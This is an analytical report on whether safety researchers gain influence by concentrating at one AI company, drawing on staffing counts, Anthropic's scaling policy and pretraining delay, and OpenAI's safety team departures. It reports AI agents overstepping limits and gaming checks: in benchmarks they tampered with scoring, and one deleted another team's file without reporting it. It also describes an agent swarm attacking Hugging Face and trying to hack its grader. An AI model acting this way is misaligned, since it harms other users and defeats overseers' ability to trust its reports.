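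The test gives each agent ordinary work in 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each version. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or does something it had no permission to do. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

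AISI had measured something similar in July 2026, but with the opposite result for the two leading companies. Models had to break into simulated computer systems, and AISI counted it as cheating if they searched for the answers online or attacked systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), published on a Chinese technology site, reported that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, and that both Claude models tried to cheat less often than all three OpenAI models.

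| Company | AISI, July 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 14.1%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%; GPT-5.5: 11.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%; Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% each; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| Google | not tested | Gemini 4 models: 8.0% to 19.5%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | not tested | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

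The percentages in the two columns aren't comparable, because the tasks and the models were different. Within Gray Swan's results, small gaps could be due to chance. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to either GPT-6.2 Astra's or Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

Rankings also depend on the kind of safety measured. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the rates are 2.9% and 6.2%. But according to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked Anthropic first in July 2026, although it graded companies rather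 than models.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private testing to AI developers. The agents in its tests worked alone, and Vaid's experiments suggest that an agent's low score may not hold in a team where another agent cheats.

### Why model behaviour says little about staffing

Models from the same company can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Neither company's safety staff is likely to have changed enough between models to explain this, so how the companies trained each model must matter more.

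Safety work could still explain some of those differences. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on the techniques used to train a model, including those meant to make it behave well, and not only on how capable the model is. But a few people may be enough to develop a good technique, which a company can then apply to every model. The people who apply it may also count as product or capabilities staff, so a headcount of safety researchers would not include them.

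Comparing companies doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI had the most safety staff in the March 2026 count, and its flagship model had the lowest cheating rate of the four companies' flagships. xAI had two or three safety staff, and its flagship had the highest rate. This fits the idea that more safety staff means better behaviour, but it would support building up the small teams, not choosing Anthropic over OpenAI. The pattern could also easily be a coincidence, since there are only four companies and they differ in money, training data, customers and much else.

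Most of the good that a company's safety researchers do may also not show up in any ranking of models. If Anthropic publishes a method and OpenAI uses it, both companies' models improve, but the gap between them may not change. Gray Swan's cheating test also doesn't cover the risks that worry these researchers most. A low rate of minor mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, doesn't show how a much more capable model would behave if it had a real chance to escape human control.

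Better evidence would come from a company whose safety staff grew or shrank sharply while its training methods stayed much the same. Outsiders can't easily look for such a case because most companies keep their headcounts private.

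## Do Anthropic's safety researchers influence what it trains and releases?

The second premise of the critical-mass argument is that a large safety group influences what its company trains and releases. Anthropic's researchers have no formal vote on either. The company's published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bases the safeguards it must have in place on its models' capabilities. Under the version Anthropic adopted in 2024, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model met the policy's requirements, and the first two officers were co-founders. The researchers' influence is therefore mostly informal, and only some kinds of it depend on how many researchers there are.

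A few safety researchers can influence what a company trains and releases. One respected researcher who is there when managers plan a training run may have more influence on the plan than fifty who hear about it afterwards. Similarly, if managers have agreed not to release a model until a team has checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, that team can hold up the release even if it has only ten members.

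The number of objectors matters much more when employees threaten to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman was back within days. But safety researchers who wanted to stop a release would be a much smaller part of their company, and they might be opposing their chief executive rather than supporting him. Their threat also gets weaker as AI agents take over more of their work.

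Researchers can also change what their colleagues consider normal. If most engineers expect a model to be tested for weeks, a manager who wants to skip the tests may never suggest it. Social scientists have studied how large a minority must be to change a group's norms.

### How large a minority has to be

*Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), by the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, describes the few women in the sales force of a large American company. Kanter called a group "skewed" if the minority made up about 15% or less, and she called members of that minority "tokens". Colleagues watched tokens closely, exaggerated how different they were, and treated them as examples of a type rather than as individuals. At about 35%, members of a minority could form alliances and begin to change the group's culture. Kanter offered these percentages as rough illustrations and didn't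 measure where one kind of group turned into another.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and three colleagues ran an experiment to look for a threshold. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same photograph of a stranger, and asked each to suggest a name. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

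The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always used a different name, whatever their partners did. The old name survived in the five groups where these people made up less than 25% of the total, but most of the other members switched in the five groups where they made up 25% or more. In one case a single extra person made the difference between failure and success, as supporters of the critical-mass argument would hope.

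But the experiment is a poor model of a frontier AI company. The participants had no reason to care which name won, so once enough people had switched, everyone else gained by joining them. Delaying a model costs a company money even if every employee agrees to it. The participants also had equal power, whereas a chief executive can overrule thousands of people. And the experimenters' helpers never gave in, while real employees compromise, want promotions and own shares.

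A quarter of Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees would be 750 people. By the March 2026 count, it had fewer than 170 safety staff, or less than 6% of its workforce, which is well inside Kanter's range for tokens. But people outside the safety teams worry about catastrophic risk too, including the founders and many engineers who joined because of the company's reputation. Outsiders don't know what share of employees have the same concerns as the safety researchers, but if half do, the researchers are far from being tokens.

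In an online forum discussion in late 2024, one participant guessed that Anthropic was still below the threshold for a good enough safety culture, but close enough that it might reach it. The participant based this guess on tens of hours spent trying to understand and influence the cultures of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and gave no percentage. The guess depended on the views of Anthropic's leaders as well as its staff.

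The participant named two things that would show the company had crossed the threshold. Its leaders would have to risk their standing by explaining clearly in public why the problem is so hard. They would also have to plan, at least in some circumstances, to campaign for governments to shut down AI development worldwide for 20 years or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, has since partly done the first but still rejects anything like the second.

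### A warning days before a release

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team sent Amodei a message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company planned to release within days. They worried that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The timing was awkward because competitors were rushing to release their own models and Anthropic was about to close an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

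The team that tests models for dangerous abilities was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. Its members worked in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. The team offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful".

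This is good evidence that safety staff can change a release date at Anthropic, but their influence here didn't depend on there being many of them. A few specialists raised the concern, and their results mattered because of the RSP, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon, and Anthropic had promised not to release one without stronger safeguards. The episode doesn't show that the staff could have overruled Amodei, since he wanted more testing time than they had asked for. Much of the story also comes from Amodei, who has an interest in how it sounds.

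### How the RSP changed

A large safety staff ought to have the most influence through the RSP, because it sets out in advance when the company's commercial plans have to wait. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It also promised to plan for such a pause, and to define each safety level before training models at the level below.

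Anthropic has since relaxed several of these promises. Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, listed the changes in a critique of the company published in late 2025. He wrote that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to plan for pauses and to define the next level in advance, and had weakened the protection that ASL-3 required against theft by its own employees. It weakened that protection in May 2025, about a week before it first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards.

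Samin objects to the changes themselves and also accuses Anthropic of not openly acknowledging them. People familiar with the leaders' thinking told Samin that the exact wording of the policy had little to do with how those leaders made decisions. If that is true, researchers who helped write the rules had less influence than a reader of the rules would think.

Samin also accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise that it may never have written down. At least two early investors got the impression that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by Anthropic's own account did so. When an outsider raised this with several employees at a social event, some replied that avoiding that had been a rough strategic priority at the time, not an explicit policy. The outsider remembered the group agreeing that the situation was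 a bit odd and then changing the subject. One conversation at a party is weak evidence, but it suggests that these employees were not holding their leaders to every promise.

Version 3 of the RSP, published in February 2026, went further than the earlier changes by dropping Anthropic's promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic said it would delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also promised regular risk reports and more outside review, and set out the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed.

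Karnofsky, whose stake in Anthropic is described above, defended the new version in a post containing the sentence "We can't leave this up to the companies". In the discussion that followed, one defender argued that a company could help bring about real checks on its own behaviour by publishing risks and inviting outside auditors. A critic answered that auditors can't force Anthropic to do anything expensive, and predicted that it would quickly abandon any safeguard that delayed a model by months.

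Anthropic almost certainly employed more safety researchers in 2026 than in 2023, yet its promise to pause had become weaker. That counts against the critical-mass argument if the researchers wanted to keep the promise. Some may not have, since even someone very worried about AI could prefer a modest rule that the company will follow to a strict one that it will drop under pressure. The company also grew quickly, so safety researchers may have become a smaller share of its staff.

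### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic weakened the promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to slow AI development and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. The essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly.

The main step was to postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as writing that the company needed time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)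 and to improve its alignment. He added that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They come from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and inference (running finished models) (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Dozens more from the same teams had already moved to alignment and security work indefinitely. The move of more than 100 may not last as long, since *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as taking place during the six weeks. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing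 clusters.

Amodei's third measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models without human guidance. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company calls the wait experimental, and it is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

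Anthropic had also held back finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. He wrote that it had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He didn't name the models or give dates for these decisions. The decisions are separate from the pretraining delay, which affects a model that doesn't exist yet.

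### How much the delay cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may set Anthropic back further than it would have in 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in three months the year before.

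Anthropic hasn't paused its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news could have affected the price.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. Another reader replied that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that someone inside Anthropic would expose a fake pause.

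That reply implies a kind of influence that doesn't depend on reaching a threshold. Suppose each employee who knows the truth has a 1% chance of revealing a deception, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 10%. With 200 people it is 87%, and with 400 it is 98%. A company with many worried employees would find it hard to lie about a pause, but the benefit of each extra person shrinks quickly once a few hundred know. Outsiders can also expose some deceptions. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to employees' access.

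### What worried employees say

Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Some sources feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees of frontier companies said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

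An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson gave the pretraining delay as an example, so Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared.

Mills doesn't say how many of the sources worked at Anthropic, or how many of those were safety researchers. The report still suggests a limit to what such employees can achieve. Some people at the two companies wanted training to stop, while Amodei continued to describe stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic chose to delay one training run by at least six weeks, which is much closer to his position than to theirs. But the employees who wanted a full stop may have been few, and without their pressure Anthropic might have chosen a shorter delay or none.

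### Founders or staff

The founders' own views, rather than the number of safety researchers, could explain most of these decisions. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. Founders with such concerns would hire many safety researchers and delay risky models, so the two would occur together even if the researchers had no influence.

Amodei's account of why he came to favour a slowdown fits this explanation fairly well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could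 take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He mentions grappling with the risks alongside his co-founders and employees, but doesn't credit pressure from staff with changing his mind.

Staff could still have influenced Amodei in ways that neither essay mentions. Much of what he knows about his models' behaviour comes from his safety researchers, and if their results changed his mind, he might not think of that as pressure. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But that post quoted Amodei's essay, so it shows that the two agreed but not who persuaded whom.

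| Decision | Date | Who pressed for it | Cost to Anthropic | Do staff numbers explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Senior safety staff; Amodei extended the tests | A short delay | No, a few specialists were enough |
| Weaker protection against theft by employees | May 2025 | Not disclosed | None; the change made the rule easier to meet | No, it went the other way |
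| RSP version 3 | February 2026 | Company leaders; Karnofsky defended it | None; it left the company freer to train | No, unless staff wanted it |
| General releases paused and internal use restricted | 2026, exact dates not given | Not disclosed | Lost revenue, amount unknown | Unclear |
| Pretraining delayed | November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Amodei in public; role of staff not disclosed | At least six weeks, partly recoverable | Possibly in part |
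| More than 100 staff moved to safety and security | Announced November 2026 | Company leaders | Fewer people working on capabilities | No, it raised the numbers |

The staff transfer is the hardest case to reconcile with the critical-mass argument. If Anthropic had fewer than 170 safety staff in March, moving more than 100 people into safety work would enlarge that group by over half, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of safety work. Leaders who can do that in a few weeks can presumably also undo it. If so, the size of the safety staff is partly a result of the leaders' caution rather than its cause.

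Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes left it little choice. He also considers the company's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the risks of superintelligence. Amodei, whose stake in Anthropic has made him a billionaire, argues in response that the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points", and that its record supports the strategy as a whole.

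A clash between the founders and most of the safety staff would be a better test, but none of these decisions clearly involved one. The staff would have some power in such a clash, because Anthropic's reputation for caution has attracted many of its employees and it would risk losing them if it became less cautious. Samin thinks this gives the company a strong reason to look faithful to its employees' values, and that nobody can be sure what it would do when it mattered most. The employees' power may matter more now that Anthropic has public shareholders, who could press for faster releases even if the founders would rather wait.

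A large safety staff could therefore be a useful safeguard against a change in Anthropic's leadership or in its leaders' views, even if it did not cause the company's decisions so far. As long as the founders and the researchers mostly agree, adding one more researcher probably makes the company only slightly more cautious.

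## What happens to small safety teams at other companies?

Another part of the critical-mass argument is that safety researchers achieve little at other companies, because managers can ignore a handful of people. OpenAI is the usual example. Since 2024 it has dissolved three teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, and the leaders of all three have left.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

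According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team got much less, only about 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike resigned a few days later, saying long-running disagreements with the company's leaders had reached a breaking point. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese financial news article that lists eight departed safety leaders.

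Other staff left more quietly. Fortune (2024) reported in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as people, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated effort.

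Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned that October after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team too. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said the new chief economist would take over part of the work but didn't say where the other staff would go. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, citing both his departure and the end of the team.

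### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI dissolved a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

Days later, news came that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) confirmed both exits in August and reported two more, by a former leader of safety teams and the head of ethics.

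OpenAI said the change would bring safety work deeper into the research teams. A spokesperson argued that good safety decisions require understanding what models can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the safety implications. This is reasonable, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can change it early. But they now answer to someone who is also responsible for making models more capable.

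In late September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

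On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

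The researchers give a different account. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, so talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

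Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information each researcher mishandled.

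David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the dismissals. Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports released with OpenAI's major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. It had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to the radio station 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

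### Were the teams too small?

OpenAI's safety teams weren't unusually small. The roughly 30 people working on AGI safety equalled about 4% of its 770 employees in late 2023. In the March 2026 count, OpenAI had about 200 safety staff. Superalignment also had a co-founder in charge and a public promise of computing power, but OpenAI still disbanded it.

So OpenAI's record is poor evidence that companies sideline small teams in particular, and better evidence that a safety team of any size needs the support of the company's leaders. A defender of the critical-mass argument could answer that 30 people were too few, and that many of the 200 may have been working on everyday product safety. That could be true, but Anthropic's safety staff may not have reached such a high threshold either.

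It is also hard to tell whether people left because managers had sidelined them, or whether the teams lost their influence because people left.

| Team | What OpenAI did | What its leaders did | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Disbanded it in May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike left that month | Too little computing power, then the departures, then the end of the team |
| AGI Readiness | Disbanded it in October 2024 | Brundage resigned that month | The two became public together |
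| Mission Alignment | Disbanded it in February 2026 | Achiam took a new post, then left in July | The end of the team |
| Safety Systems | Put it under a research leader in July 2026 | Heidecke left | Unclear, since the news of both came out together |

Superalignment is the clearest case of people leaving after the company failed to support them. Some departures also caused others, as with the policy researcher who followed Brundage. Each departure leaves the remaining staff with fewer allies, so a team can fall apart even if nobody in management wants it to.

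Anthropic has contributed to this by hiring many safety researchers from OpenAI, including Leike. If OpenAI's teams are weak partly because their members moved to Anthropic, that weakness isn't an independent reason for others to move too. As more researchers follow the advice to concentrate in one company, the claim that safety teams elsewhere are weak becomes more accurate.

Some people who worked on safety at OpenAI didn't feel sidelined, though. Korbak and his two colleagues wrote after their dismissal that until then they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the company had encouraged them to consult outside experts. Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang helped lead its programme for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni discussed his work with board members and top executives.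 Few junior researchers at any company have that much access, but it didn't prevent their dismissal.

### Ten people on the inside

The best-known argument for having a few safety researchers at a careless company is in *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025). Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, and developed many of the ideas with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt. Shlegeris imagines a company rushing to build powerful AI. Its managers sometimes talk about the risks but don't take misalignment seriously, while ten employees do.

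People in this company can start projects without much permission, so the ten have some freedom. But they have very little standing, and they can carry on only as long as it is easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Anything they do therefore has to use few resources and must not make other people's work harder, or managers will reverse it.

Even so, Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. Many more worried people would be working elsewhere, including at other AI companies, and could develop safety measures for the ten to put in place. A large group that produces work other companies can use therefore has a reason to want small groups at those companies.

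Commenters on the post disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. If the company has 1,000 researchers, an equal share for the ten would be 1%. One commenter argued for a higher number because they thought managers would approve extra computing power for projects that were obviously reasonable and had other uses for the company. Shlegeris then suggested 3%.

A commenter named Rohin, who drew on experience at Google, expected a team of ten safety researchers to get less than 1% of a company's computing power, and estimated about 0.3%. Safety teams usually need less computing power than teams that make models more capable. Managers would also probably consider the team's projects less useful than other research, since otherwise somebody else would already be doing them.

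Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for its researchers. An equal share for the ten safety researchers would be $100 million, or $10 million each. With 3% of the budget they would get $300 million, three times the average per researcher, and with 0.3% they would get $30 million, less than a third of the average. Rohin didn't think the difference was decisive, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

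OpenAI's record gives a check on these guesses. If AGI safety staff were about 4% of the company and Superalignment got 1 to 2% of the computing power, the team received between a quarter and a half of an equal share. That is much closer to Rohin's estimate than to 3%, even though Superalignment had far more standing than the ten people in the post. The comparison is approximate because the 30 AGI safety staff weren't all on that team.

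Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had even promised Superalignment. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of only the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. If that was 100 units, the promise was worth 20. If the company's computing power doubled every year, it would have 1,600 units four years later, and 20 units would be 1.25% of that.

### Why most safety measures need other people's help

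Rohin's main objection was that the ten people lacked standing. Rohin thought there were "approximately zero useful things" they could do without making somebody else's work harder. In a company with more than 1,000 employees, even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting its members. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers tend to get something barely working and move on, so they need a good reason to risk breaking it.

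One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that Rohin was relying too much on experience there. Rohin accepted that this was possible but expected most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to recognise the problem of information not reaching people. Rohin also conceded that at least one kind of safety measure would make so little extra work for others that the ten could probably introduce it.

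The warnings that OpenAI's executives ignored fit Rohin's view. Better security would have slowed the tests, which the executives wanted finished quickly. Emails signed by ten or even fifty employees might not have changed their minds, because they objected to the delay, not to how few people had signed. If most useful measures burden others, a safety team can't do much without executives' approval.

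A large team can do more of the extra work itself and is more likely to include someone the affected engineers already trust. But a small team can have such a person too, so the argument depends a lot on who the researchers are, not just how many there are. Rohin doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, and someone defending the post agreed that at least a few of the ten would need unusual political skill.

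A careless company could also make the team's position worse than the post assumes. Commenters suggested that it might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble, or block them from publishing evidence of danger. It might also restrict its most important work to a small trusted group. Growing the team from ten to fifty wouldn't solve any of these problems, and may worry a company that distrusts safety researchers even more.

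### Who replaces the people who leave

Karnofsky, whose family has a large stake in Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that he considered the ten-person model legitimate. But he thought that people who had chosen "a company that needs me more" had come away disappointed, and felt worse about how it had gone than people who had joined a more responsible one. He predicted that anyone joining a company with nobody working on safety would have "a terrible time".

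This matches what one commenter on Shlegeris's post had heard from many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers weren't cautious enough. Most had left because they found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, not in protest. Another commenter counted about six people who had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former employee in the discussion said they had left partly because OpenAI's leaders seemed untrustworthy, and that bad safety policies weren't a significant factor.

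Safety researchers' disappointment with a company is weak evidence about their impact there. Someone who is miserable at a careless company can still prevent a serious accident, while a happier researcher at Anthropic does work that others would have done anyway. People who were content to stay at OpenAI or Google DeepMind may also be less likely to discuss their careers with Karnofsky. But unhappy people tend to leave, and a safety measure that depends on one person may lapse when that person leaves.

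Karnofsky also said that most companies want at least somebody doing good safety work, so when their safety staff leave, they move capabilities researchers into the job. Suppose an experienced safety researcher would do ten units of useful work at such a company, and a capabilities researcher in the same job would do seven. The experienced researcher then adds only three units by being there, and also frees the capabilities researcher to keep making models more capable.

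That weakens the case for joining a careless company, but it also weakens the claim that safety collapses there when specialists leave. New safety staff may also care more about the risks once they have studied them. Whether they can replace an experienced researcher depends on the work. A good engineer can learn to run an existing safety test fairly quickly, but might not realise that the test misses something important.

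OpenAI's record only partly supports Karnofsky. The company quickly named an interim successor to Heidecke, who had replaced an earlier head of safety systems in 2024. But when Superalignment ended, OpenAI moved safety researchers to other teams, the reverse of what Karnofsky describes. The narrow 2025 headcount listed 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, about the same as the 16 who remained in August 2024, so the company had not obviously refilled those posts by then.

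### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's safety team is fairly small, with perhaps 30 to 40 technical staff in 2025, but it has lasted better than OpenAI's. It has lost people to Anthropic, but without a series of public resignations like OpenAI's. It has also released tools that outside researchers can use to study DeepMind's open models.

A team that size clearly achieves more than next to nothing, but its influence over what Google releases is harder to see. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's tests. The safety team may have lacked the time or authority to fix Flash, or the problem may have appeared only in tests the team didn't run.

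Meta had five technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount, but its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, has called for more caution. In a comment on an open letter in July 2026, Zhao warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" from AI that could soon outperform the best people at almost everything. Five researchers with the chief scientist's support could have more influence than fifty whose managers disagree with them, but there is no public record of what Meta's team has changed.

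xAI, with its two or three safety staff, comes closest to the company in Shlegeris's post, and its Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than the other companies' flagship models. This fits the claim that a handful of people achieve very little. But it fits equally well with xAI not wanting much safety work done, in which case both the tiny team and the model's behaviour have the same cause.

### Staff acting across companies

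A safety researcher with few allies at their own company may have hundreds at others. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They urged their employers to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

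A larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It soon had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The dismissed researchers counted 394 from OpenAI, about a third of the total. Their letter also credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", so one safety researcher at OpenAI helped shape a campaign that spread well beyond the company.

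Company leaders supported the letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026), and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what staff can achieve against their leaders' wishes. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may value their privacy, but that is a high number for a letter their bosses supported.

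Researchers had a more direct effect on OpenAI's politics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a small group of elite researchers with "extraordinary influence" at OpenAI and other leading companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California requiring independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped bring about this change.

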